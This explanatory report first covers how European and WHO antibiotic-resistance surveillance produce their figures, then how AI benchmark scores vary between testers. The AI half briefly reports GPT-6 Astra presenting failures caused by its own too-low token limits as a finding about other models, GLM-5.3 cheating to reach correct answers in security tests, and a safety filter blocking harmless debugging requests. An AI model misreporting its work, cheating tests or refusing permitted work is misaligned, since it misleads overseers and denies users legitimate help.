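Starting with the 2019 data, EARS-Net has accepted only results based on EUCAST breakpoints. Before that, it encouraged laboratories to use EUCAST but also accepted other standards. The EU measures progress towards its resistance targets against a 2019 baseline, so switches from CLSI to EUCAST should not distort that comparison, although revisions to EUCAST's breakpoints still can.

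ECDC uses the S, I and R categories as laboratories reported them because MICs and zone diameters are missing from much of the data, so it cannot reinterpret old results using new breakpoints. Where EUCAST has separate breakpoints for meningitis, ECDC also cannot tell which breakpoint a laboratory used, but it expects this to have little effect because few of the patients have meningitis.

For a family of drugs, ECDC uses the most resistant result. An isolate that is I to imipenem and R to meropenem counts as resistant to carbapenems. A laboratory that tests both drugs therefore has two chances to find carbapenem resistance instead of one.

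ECDC weights each country's percentage by its population to get a European average. Suppose a country of 80 million people reports 500 isolates, 10% of them resistant, and a country of 5 million reports 5,000 isolates, 30% of them resistant. Pooling the isolates would give 28% resistance, because most of them came from the small country. Weighting by population gives 11%, which is the better estimate for the two countries' combined population but depends heavily on the large country's 500 isolates.

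### Estimating the cases outside the network

ECDC also estimates incidence, the number of resistant bloodstream infections per 100,000 people per year. Most national networks do not include every hospital, so ECDC scales up the reported cases using coverage, the share of the population that the participating laboratories serve:

estimated incidence = resistant cases reported ÷ (population × coverage)

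If a country of 10 million people reports 400 resistant cases and surveillance covers 80% of its population, the cases come from 8 million people and the incidence is 5 per 100,000. At 60% coverage, they come from 6 million people and the incidence is 6.7 per 100,000.

The two results differ by a third, although the laboratories counted the same cases. Coverage is itself an estimate by national experts. ECDC notes that the exact share is often hard to establish because hospitals' catchment areas overlap and people seek treatment outside their home area.

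Errors in estimated coverage distort incidence estimates most where coverage is low. Romania put its 2024 coverage at 15%, so each reported case counts as almost seven. If the real figure were 20%, the estimated incidence would fall by a quarter. The same five-point error in a country with 90% coverage would change the estimate by about 5%.

The formula also assumes that resistant infections are as common among people outside the network as among people inside it. If the network consists mostly of large city hospitals that take the sickest patients, scaling up their cases will exaggerate the national total. ECDC therefore asks countries to rate how well their regions, hospitals and isolates represent the whole, and Romania rated itself low on all three.

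### Two countries with 100% coverage

A laboratory finds a bloodstream infection only if somebody takes a blood culture, which means putting the patient's blood into bottles of nutrient to see whether bacteria grow. A network with high coverage can therefore still miss infections. The table gives ECDC's figures for some of the countries in 2024. A patient-day is one patient spending one day in hospital.

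| Country | Coverage | Blood culture sets per 1,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 100% | 265.8 |
| Lithuania | 100% | 14.6 |
| Portugal | 98% | 205.1 |
| Hungary | 90% | 21.9 |
| Bulgaria | 45% | 12.2 |
| Spain | 29% | 588.1 |
| Poland | 20% | 57.7 |
| Romania | 15% | 32.9 |

Denmark and Lithuania both have complete coverage and rate their data as highly representative, but Danish hospitals take 18 times as many blood cultures per patient-day. ECDC warns that countries may define a blood culture set or a patient-day differently, which could explain some of the differences in the table. Spain's figure, more than one set for every two patient-days, is so high that a difference in definitions seems likely. But definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Denmark and Lithuania.

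When hospitals take few blood cultures, they miss many infections, so one of the two main measures of resistance, incidence, comes out too low. The other, the percentage of isolates that are resistant, comes out too high if doctors take blood mainly from patients who are very ill or whose treatment has failed. If a country starts testing more widely, its resistance percentage could fall and its incidence rise in the same year, with no change in the bacteria.

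The two measures can also diverge for good medical reasons. The invented figures below are for a country of 10 million people with full coverage.

| Situation | Infections found | Resistant | Percentage resistant | Resistant cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 4.0 |
| All infections increase by half | 3,000 | 600 | 20% | 6.0 |
| Better hygiene prevents mostly susceptible infections | 1,200 | 360 | 30% | 3.6 |
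| Doctors take more blood cultures and find milder cases | 3,000 | 500 | 17% | 5.0 |

In the second row, a report that gave only percentages would show no change, although 200 more people had a resistant infection. In the third row, the percentage rises sharply although fewer people have a resistant infection. A doctor choosing a drug for a patient with a bloodstream infection needs the percentage, because it gives the chance that the drug will fail. To know how much harm resistance does, a health ministry needs the incidence.

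### How GLASS collects its data

GLASS has to accommodate countries with anywhere from a few microbiology laboratories to hundreds. In its *GLASS manual for antimicrobial resistance surveillance in common bacteria causing human infection* (2023), WHO asks each country for a national coordinating centre, at least one reference laboratory and a set of surveillance sites, usually hospitals or clinics. A country can begin with a single site and add more over time. The coordinating centre sends national results to WHO every year, as totals or as anonymous records of individual patients.

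European results take a longer route. ECDC passes the EARS-Net data to WHO's regional office for Europe, which passes them on to GLASS.

GLASS covers more kinds of infection than EARS-Net. Its latest results cover infections of the bloodstream, urinary tract and gut, and gonorrhoea. The 2023 manual added spinal fluid, lung samples and five more bacteria, including *P. aeruginosa*, but the results published in 2025 still covered the original four types of infection. GLASS recommends both EUCAST and CLSI standards, according to the study of the hospital in Laos, so some of the difference between two countries' figures may come from using different breakpoints.

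Countries can send GLASS two kinds of data. Isolate-based data cover only patients in whom the laboratory found one of the listed bacteria. Sample-based data cover everyone who had a sample taken, including those whose sample grew nothing. If a hospital takes blood from 1,000 patients and finds *E. coli* in 80, including resistant *E. coli* in 20, isolate-based data show that 25% of the *E. coli* infections were resistant. Sample-based data also show that 2% of the patients tested had a resistant *E. coli* infection. WHO prefers sample-based data because they give some idea of how common the infections are and show sudden changes in the number of patients tested.

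Neither kind includes people whom nobody tested. Some people with an infection never seek care, or buy antibiotics from a pharmacy. Others reach a clinic that has no laboratory, or see a doctor who treats them without taking a sample. WHO lists several ways in which this can distort the results:

- Many patients give a sample only after treatment has failed, as in the second hospital at the start of this section.
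- Doctors often treat simple bladder infections without a test, so urine results come disproportionately from complicated cases and overstate resistance.
- Many surveillance sites are large hospitals in main cities, whose results may be right for those hospitals and wrong for a rural clinic.
- Some laboratories test a second-choice drug only on isolates that resist the first choice.

Testing a second-choice drug only on isolates that resist the first-choice drug can greatly inflate the reported resistance. Suppose 20 of 100 isolates resist the first-choice drug, and 8 of those 20 also resist the second-choice drug, which works on all the others. A laboratory that tests the second drug only on the 20 will report 40% resistance to it, when the true figure is 8%. ECDC has the same concern about new drugs for carbapenem-resistant infections, and warns that if many results are missing, the resistance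 percentage is probably inflated.

### Who takes part

*Surveillance and monitoring of antimicrobial resistance* (Schnall, Rajkhowa and colleagues, 2019) described early GLASS data as self-reported, uneven and drawn from few isolates at a handful of sites. By then, only 70 countries had enrolled, and fewer than 50 had reported resistance rates in the most recent round.

WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. Data for 2023 came from 104 countries and territories, up from 25 for 2016. The table shows the share of countries in each WHO region that took part, excluding three territories, and the median resistance, which the next part explains.

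| WHO region | Countries that reported 2023 data | Median resistance |
|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | 10 of 11 (90.9%) | 31.1% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 16 of 21 (76.2%) | 30.0% |
| Europe | 31 of 53 (58.5%) | 10.2% |
| Africa | 27 of 47 (57.4%) | 19.6% |
| Western Pacific | 10 of 27 (37.0%) | 9.1% |
| Americas | 7 of 35 (20.0%) | 14.7% |

The figure for the Americas comes from seven of 35 countries. Regional figures can also change when a country moves between regions. WHO's member states moved Indonesia from the South-East Asia Region to the Western Pacific Region in May 2025, too late for the 2025 analysis. Both regions' figures may therefore change in the next analysis even if resistance does not.

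WHO notes that the 104 countries and territories hold more than 70% of the world's population, but most of those people live far from any surveillance site or will never have a sample taken. The number of infections with test results per million inhabitants is a better measure of GLASS's coverage. For bloodstream infections, it ranges from almost none to about 2,000 a year.

The national systems also vary in quality. Only 48 of the 104 countries (46.2%) reported having all the core components that WHO recommends, which include quality checks on the reference laboratory and the wider network. WHO separately scored the completeness of each country's data, including details such as patients' ages and the types of infection covered, and the overall score was 53.8%.

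### What "one in six" means

WHO's main finding was that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide in 2023 were resistant to antibiotics. News reports repeated the figure, and Halsey (2025) wrote that one in six infections now resist standard treatments. Most readers would assume that WHO counted the infections and found a sixth of them resistant.

WHO estimated resistance for 93 combinations of infection type, bacterium and drug, such as bloodstream infection, *E. coli* and imipenem. The median of the 93 estimates was 17.2%, or about one in six. A quarter of the combinations had resistance below 3.5%, and a quarter had resistance above 39.5%.

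Each combination counts once, whether it represents millions of infections or a few thousand. The same infection also often counts as resistant in one combination and susceptible in another, because resistance depends on the antibiotic. Worldwide, 44.8% of *E. coli* bloodstream infections are resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, a family of widely used hospital antibiotics, but only 2.4% are resistant to imipenem.

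Median resistance across several drugs can be low even when resistance to one of them is high. For gonorrhoea, WHO gives a median of about 0.8%, because resistance is below 1% for four of the six drugs tested, including the main treatment, ceftriaxone. Resistance to the other two is 12.6% and 75.0%, and the higher figure is for ciprofloxacin, once a standard treatment for gonorrhoea.

The median also depends on which drugs are on the list. Suppose a system tracks five combinations with resistance of 2%, 10%, 17%, 40% and 60%, so the median is 17%. If it adds two last-resort drugs with resistance of 1% and 3%, the median drops to 10%, even though resistance in the original five combinations hasn't changed.

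WHO warns in a note that the median does not reflect the full variation between combinations. The median is a reasonable way to compare regions in the same year, because WHO applies the same list to all of them. But "one in six" is close to meaningless as a measure of the share of infections that are hard to treat, and the figures for single combinations are much more useful.

### Do poorly monitored countries have more resistance?

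Countries that test less tend to report more resistance. Across 95 countries, WHO found a correlation of −0.74 between how many bloodstream infections per million people had test results and the country's median resistance in such infections. In a straight-line model, testing coverage would account for about 55% of the variation in reported resistance between countries.

WHO offers two explanations, which can both be true. The first is that these countries do have more resistance. A country with few laboratories often also has weak infection control, and its doctors have to guess which antibiotic will work and may choose stronger drugs to be safe. The second is that the data are biased, because the few laboratories are in large hospitals that see the most severe infections and the patients for whom other treatments have failed.

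The correlation cannot show how much each explanation contributes. WHO found an almost identical correlation, −0.77, between resistance and an index of access to basic health services. Countries with poor health services tend to have both more drug-resistant infections and fewer laboratories, so either explanation would produce both correlations. Each country's median also covers only the combinations it reported, so a country that tests fewer drugs may have a different median for that reason alone.

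Knight, in *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report*, asks whether anyone can trust the pattern when routine testing leans so heavily towards patients whose first treatment is failing. The poorest regions have very little testing capacity. In sub-Saharan Africa, 1.3% of clinical laboratories are assigned to test for bacteria, and 18% of those have automated systems for susceptibility tests, or about one in 430 of all clinical laboratories. WHO also reviewed published studies and often found even higher resistance than in the GLASS data. This only weakly supports the first explanation, because WHO suspects that the studies come mostly from large hospitals and so have the same bias.

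WHO tries to correct for the problem with a statistical model that adjusts for patients' age and sex, because resistance varies with both, and for surveillance coverage. As Knight describes it, the model estimates how resistance varies with coverage and then predicts what a country would report if its coverage were higher.

This correction is weak because it relies on a relation whose cause is in doubt. If sampling bias explains the relation, the correction moves a poorly monitored country's figure closer to the truth. But if such countries really have more resistance, wider testing would not lower their figures to the level of well-monitored countries, and the model would understate their resistance. Knight welcomes the attempt and asks researchers to interpret the results with this in mind. She also hopes that WHO will publish more of the model's underlying results.

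Better sampling could show how much of the resistance in routine data is due to bias. WHO's manual describes a national survey in which a country picks hospitals at random, including ones without a laboratory. For up to a year, staff take blood from every patient who meets a fixed definition of a suspected infection and send it to the nearest laboratory with quality checks. If such a survey found 20% resistance where routine data showed 50%, most of the 30-point difference would be bias. A survey would still miss people who never reach a hospital, and it costs much more than reusing routine results.

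The trends are easier to trust than the levels. The number of bloodstream infections with test results rose by a median of 20% a year in the countries that report to GLASS. Knight argues that wider testing should add milder cases and lower the resistance percentage, so a rise despite this is probably real. Resistance to imipenem in *K. pneumoniae* bloodstream infections rose by about 15% a year between 2018 and 2023, fast enough to double in five years. The argument would fail if the newly added hospitals had patients with unusually resistant infections. But the EU's figures have also risen, in countries where surveillance was well established before 2018.

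### The EU's figures for 2025

In 2023 the EU's governments agreed on three targets for resistant bloodstream infections, to be met by 2030. They chose incidence as the measure, so a country cannot meet a target by testing more patients with mild, susceptible infections. *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* (Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest results, for 2025. The figures are estimated infections per 100,000 people in the EU. MRSA stands for methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*.

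| Resistant bacterium | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2019 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA | 4.50 | 4.56 | −19.0% | 4.79 (−15%) |
| *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins | 11.08 | 12.13 | +16.4% | 9.38 (−10%) |
| *K. pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems | 3.50 | 3.75 | +72.0% | 2.07 (−5%) |

The EU has met its MRSA target but is moving away from its targets for *E. coli* and *K. pneumoniae*. To reach those by 2030, it would have to cut the incidence by 23% for *E. coli* and by 45% for *K. pneumoniae*. Fourteen countries had reached their own recommended target for MRSA, but only three had for *E. coli* and five for *K. pneumoniae*.

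Countries can correct old data, and the size of past corrections gives a rough idea of how much these figures might still change. A year earlier, ECDC had given the 2024 figures as 4.48, 11.03 and 3.51. The corrections were tiny compared with the 2025 rises in *E. coli* and *K. pneumoniae*. The rise in MRSA, 0.06, was only three times its correction, so that one year is weak evidence of an upward trend, though Giske and colleagues point out that MRSA incidence also rose the year before.

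Corrections of this kind do not reveal errors in coverage or changes in testing habits. Giske and colleagues say that the EU figures can hide large differences between countries and years in blood culture rates, coverage and representativeness. If hospitals took more blood cultures in 2025, some of the 9% rise in *E. coli* could come from that. The 72% rise in carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* is much harder to explain this way, particularly as MRSA fell over the same six years, when more blood cultures would have turned up more of it too.

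These results do not contradict WHO's finding that *E. coli* resistance to the same cephalosporins was stable worldwide between 2018 and 2023. WHO measured the percentage of infections that were resistant, and the EU measures the number of resistant infections per person.

### How old the figures are

Both systems publish by calendar year, so a report combines results up to a year apart in age. Halsey dates WHO's latest report to 13 October 2025.

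| System | Year of infection | Published | Age of the results when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLASS | 2023 | October 2025 | 21 to 33 months |
| EARS-Net | 2024 | November 2025 | 10 to 22 months |
| EARS-Net | 2025 | November 2026 | 10 to 22 months |

The tests take a day or two, so nearly all of the delay comes from collecting and checking the data. ECDC asks countries for each year's results in the following year, as its *Reporting protocol for antimicrobial resistance (AMR)* shows for the 2024 data. It extracted those data from its database on 19 August 2025, more than seven months after the year ended, and took about three more months to analyse and publish them.

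Gaps in the data can take longer to fill. France did not send complete data on individual isolates for 2023, so ECDC used values halfway between the French results for 2022 and 2024, and had to wait for the 2024 results to do so.

Figures that combine surveillance data with further research are even older. In November 2026, Giske and colleagues cited ECDC's estimate for 2020 of more than 35,000 deaths a year from resistant infections in the EU and its three partner countries.

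These delays do little harm when resistance changes slowly. Worldwide, 44.8% of *E. coli* bloodstream infections were resistant to third-generation cephalosporins in 2023. That share was rising by about 1% of its value a year, so it would be around 46% in 2025, too small a difference to change any treatment guideline. A doctor treating a patient will look at the hospital's own antibiogram rather than a world average.

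Publishing more often would also produce noisier figures. A small country might average 48 cases of a certain resistant infection a year, or four a month. By chance alone, one month could bring one case and another eight, and health officials would often have to explain meaningless changes. The yearly count would normally stay within about 14 of its average. Annual reporting also gives countries time to remove duplicates and correct mistakes.

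The delay matters more when resistance is growing quickly. Resistance to imipenem in *K. pneumoniae* was 16.7% in 2023. If it kept rising by 15% a year, it had reached about 22% by 2025, when WHO published the 2023 figure. A single hospital can go from no cases to an outbreak in weeks, too quickly for an annual report to help. For urgent cases, GLASS has a separate channel through which countries can report new kinds of resistance as they emerge, and ECDC publishes rapid risk assessments, including four updates so far on carbapenem-resistant relatives of *E. coli*.

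### A gene that surveillance missed

Alerts work only for threats that somebody has recognised. In November 2015, Yi-Yun Liu, Jianzhong Shen and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that they had found a new gene, *mcr-1*, which makes bacteria resistant to the last-resort drug colistin. Farmers in China and elsewhere had given animals large amounts of colistin. Microbiologists already knew of colistin resistance, but they thought it came from mutations, which a bacterium passes on only to its descendants. *mcr-1* sits on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, even across species.

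The gene was already common by then. Liu and colleagues found it in *E. coli* from 21% of the slaughtered pigs and 15% of the raw meat samples they tested between 2011 and 2014. They also found it in about 1% of samples from hospital patients.

Other researchers then searched their own collections for *mcr-1*. Within a month, a Danish team led by Henrik Hasman had checked stored DNA sequences from about 3,000 bacteria and found the gene in one Danish patient's bloodstream infection from 2015 and in five isolates from imported chicken meat, the oldest from 2012. In China, Zhangqi Shen and colleagues tested 1,611 stored *E. coli* isolates from chickens, dating back to 1970. The earliest isolates with the gene were from the 1980s. The gene appeared only occasionally until 2009, when it began to spread rapidly, and by 2014 it was in 30% of the isolates.

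So the gene had existed for about thirty years, and had been spreading fast for six, before anybody described it. Publishing the usual figures sooner would have made little difference, because many laboratories did not test for colistin resistance at all and the common tests were unreliable. Even a correct R would not have shown whether the cause was a mutation or a gene that could move between bacterial species.

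The stored material let researchers look for *mcr-1*, which nobody had thought to do when the samples were taken. A table of S, I and R categories from the same years would not have allowed this. Frozen isolates are the most useful material to keep, because a laboratory can grow them again and run any test on them, including tests invented later. DNA sequences are cheaper to keep and much faster to search, as the Danish team showed, but searching them can find only genes that somebody has already linked to resistance.

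## Can capability scores for AI models be compared between testers?

A benchmark for AI models usually has fixed questions but no fixed way of asking them. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of 198 very hard science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compared four public programs for running this one. Each used differently worded instructions. Their default temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, ranged from 0 to 1. EUCAST and CLSI each prescribe a test method along with their breakpoints, but AI testers mostly write their own methods.

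For GPQA-Diamond, this freedom has little effect on scores. Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, a model from OpenAI, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The test has 198 questions, so if a model's true score is 77%, its measured score has a standard error of about 3 points, and a single run could easily give anything from 71% to 83%. Epoch saw a similar spread when it repeated the test without changing anything. Developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond also match those of independent testers.

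### Scaffolds and budgets

The differences grow when a model works as an agent, running programs, reading files and searching the web over many steps. To do this, it needs software that testers call a scaffold, which controls the model's tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, Epoch found that changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

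The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, reported a gap of about that size in September 2025. It found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 solved about 55% of SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek had reported 66%. DeepSeek had used an in-house scaffold, so both figures can be correct.

Giving all models the same scaffold makes them easier to compare, but may understate what a model can do in the product its developer built around it. A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs the best scaffold available, but the result then depends on how much work went into building it.

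Scaffolds also improve over time, which makes it hard to say how much of a rise in scores comes from the models. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it tested newer models and a stronger scaffold together. Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Scaffolds alone can't easily explain a rise that large, but these figures don't show how much of it came from the models.

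A tester also has to decide how long a model may work. Models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text, and most tests limit how many a model can use. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with a score of 65. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model used 275 million tokens to reach that score, almost four times the median for competing systems, and took 45 minutes per task on average. A tester with a lower limit might have stopped it before it finished.

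*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial of AI on Epoch's own work. As part of the trial, Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to test other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. If a model would otherwise have answered 80% of questions correctly, losing 22% of its runs at random would reduce its score to about 62%.

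### The same model from different companies

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many companies run such models for customers. Testers often use one of these companies instead of buying their own hardware. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the company that hosted them, and found that every model's score varied between companies.

The faults were mundane. Some hosts rejected requests because too many arrived at once, and others cut answers off early. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, but several hosts allowed fewer. One host never received the reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

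In its experiment, Epoch counted a question as wrong if it still produced an error after three retries. For the scores it normally publishes, it retries until the errors are gone. The experiment therefore overstates how far off published scores are, at least those from careful testers.

Even the way a tester's program connects to the model can affect the score. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with simulated customers, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI reported that using its newer interface raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3 points.

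Nearly all of these faults lower the score. They also affect new models most, because hosts need time to fix their software and independent testers want to publish within days of a release. A quick independent test of a new open-weight model is therefore more likely to underrate it than overrate it. Random variation in an MIC, by contrast, can make the result too high or too low.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and later re-released it with an added safety filter, which passes blocked cybersecurity requests to an older and weaker model. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives results from before and after on the company's own benchmarks:

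| Benchmark | June release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: diagnosing faults | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The filter also stopped harmless debugging requests, which explains why almost all of the loss was in diagnosing faults. Two testers who tried "Fable 5" a month apart could get the same score on professional work and scores 19 points apart on debugging, without either making a mistake. The lower score is right for someone who wants to know what customers get, but misleading for someone who wants to know what the underlying model could do if the filter failed.

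### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Scores also depend on how the answers are marked. For multiple-choice tests, a short program looks for the chosen letter and can miss it if the model writes its answer in an unexpected form. For open questions, testers often have a second AI model mark the answers, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score.

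The answer key may also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically meaningless. A model that solved all 99 correctly would score at most about 84%, and a higher score would suggest that it had seen the key. The reviewers picked questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate for the whole exam may be lower.

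Sometimes testers leave questions out. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties with the others. Suppose a model solves 70% of the 477. Its score on all 500 could be from 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. This range is small, but developers often announce new records by smaller margins.

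Leaked questions are harder to deal with. If a model was trained on the questions and answers, its score partly measures memory. *How far behind are open models?* looked for signs of this in 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models, which only their developers can run, by about 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

Leaks could explain this pattern if they helped the developers of open-weight models more than they helped competitors. But developers can also practise for a famous test without seeing its answers, and private tests may cover skills in which open-weight models are weaker. With only about 110 data points, the comparison cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that the choice between public and private tests can double the measured gap.

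Testers can check whether a model relies on memory by giving it new material. Epoch had AI models play the video game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old, so the models had probably read a lot about it. It then had them play the sequel, released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest level and 35% at the sequel's. However, the sequel's hardest level is easier, and top human players win about 95% of games there, compared with 85% in the original. The result makes it unlikely that memory explains all of the models' success, but it does not show how much memory helped.

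### Right once or right every time

A benchmark score usually comes from one try per question. Testers sometimes allow several tries and count a question as solved if any try is right, or only if all of them are. The table shows how far apart the results are with five tries, if the tries are independent.

| Chance of success per try | At least one of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
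| 80% | over 99.9% | 32.8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59.0% |
| 97% | over 99.9% | 85.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95.1% |

The last column is the chance of success per try raised to the fifth power. For 97%, that is 0.97⁵, or about 0.86, so a model that succeeds on 97% of single tries will fail at least once in about one in seven sets of five tries.

The relevant column depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants an agent to do its bookkeeping needs the agent to be right every time. An attacker trying to break into a computer system may need only one success and can try as often as they like, so a test for dangerous abilities should allow many attempts.

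Treating repeated tries at a question as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose two models both score 97% when asked each question once. The first has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, while the second always fails the same 3% of questions and gets the rest right. If a tester asks each question five times and requires five correct answers, the first model's score drops to 86% and the second's stays at 97%.

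*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average was 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a whole group.

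If errors were independent, a 97% success rate per try would give an 88.5% chance of four successes in a row, and 96% would give 84.9%. The measured average is close to these figures, so these models' errors seem to be spread widely rather than confined to a few impossible groups. Weaker models did much worse. One reached only 18.6% by the strict measure, although nearly every group had at least one success.

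These figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which it would be surprising for a leading model to fail, much as DTU chooses difficult strains. Problems in recognizing what was in an image also caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that uses a model only for text should expect fewer failures.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) was stricter, counting a model as passing a benchmark only if it answered every question correctly. It looked for the hardest benchmark each model could pass, using mathematics tests that range from single operations to high-school problems. The paper first had to revise the questions, because a single wrong answer in a test's key would make even a perfectly reliable model fail.

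### Joint tests by governments

The simplest way to find out how much scores differ between testers is to have several of them test the same model. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and the network has organised exercises of this kind.

In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They looked at its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages and its tendency to make up facts missing from a given text. They treated the exercise as a pilot for working out how to test together.

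The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in different languages. Participants gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the same prompts translated into ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered five subjects, among them violent crime, privacy and attempts to get around a model's rules. Both people and an AI model marked the answers.

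The safeguards turned out stronger in some languages than in others. But how often the AI marker agreed with the human markers also varied by language, so an apparent difference between, say, French and Telugu could come partly from the marking. The institutes could not have noticed this without the human markers.

In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. The participants tested a mix of open-weight and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused more on problems with the test methods than on the scores, because methods for testing agents were still immature.

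The three exercises were useful for improving methods, but they are far too small to show how much two institutes' scores normally differ. DTU's exercises can show this for laboratories because they have hundreds of participants and expected results. The AI network has about ten members, and for many tasks nobody knows what a model's "correct" score would be.

Several organisations have also tested the same model without coordinating. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 2026, and at least four testers examined its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. The paper cites an assessment by CAISI, which ranked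 GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in this field. Epoch also ranked it first among open-weight models, and slightly below Mythos Preview.

This is good agreement, particularly as Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, while CAISI and Epoch do not. But the testers agree only on rank and general ability, and each used its own tasks and scale. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in some tests by the security company Irregular. A grader that checks only the final answer would count such results as successes. Whether that is an error depends on the question being asked. A real attacker would not mind if the model cheated, but a cheat that works only because of a flaw in the test is little evidence about real attacks.

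### Three months behind or seven?

Governments and companies want to know how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the abilities of the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model about three months behind in December 2026. Two months earlier, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had estimated a gap more than twice as long for cybersecurity. Other estimates come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

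| Tester | What it measured | Date (2026) | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | May | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | September | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Checking furniture assembly from photos | September | about 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December | 3 months |

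Part of the difference comes from when a tester stops counting. Raschka's leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. Moonshot published the weights 64 days later, on 4 November, but by 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how long Moonshot took to match Anthropic's score, while the second measures how long before 3 December Anthropic had reached the best open-weight score.

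The October estimate also measures the gap up to the day of the comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between March's GPT-5.4 (157) and April's GPT-5.5 (162). But GLM-5.3 was already available by mid-September, when CAISI assessed it, so counting only up to its release would shorten the gap by at least a month.

The two estimates also concern different models, since Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Epoch made its comparison. A later test removes this difference. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 at breaking into three simulated computer networks. Mythos 5 represented the best closed models of June 2026. Kimi's weights came out in November, so on this test it was about five months behind at release, compared with two months on Raschka's general index.

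Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be real. Open-weight models trail by more in cybersecurity than in general ability, and a single figure for "the gap" hides this. The evidence is still thin, because there are only three test networks, and Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on Epoch's cybersecurity index also rest on only a few tests.

Some of these estimates are less precise than they look. Raschka looks for the first closed model that reached the same score. Because new records come only every few weeks or months, the result can move only in jumps, like an MIC in a doubling series. A slightly lower score can match an earlier model and add weeks to the gap. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

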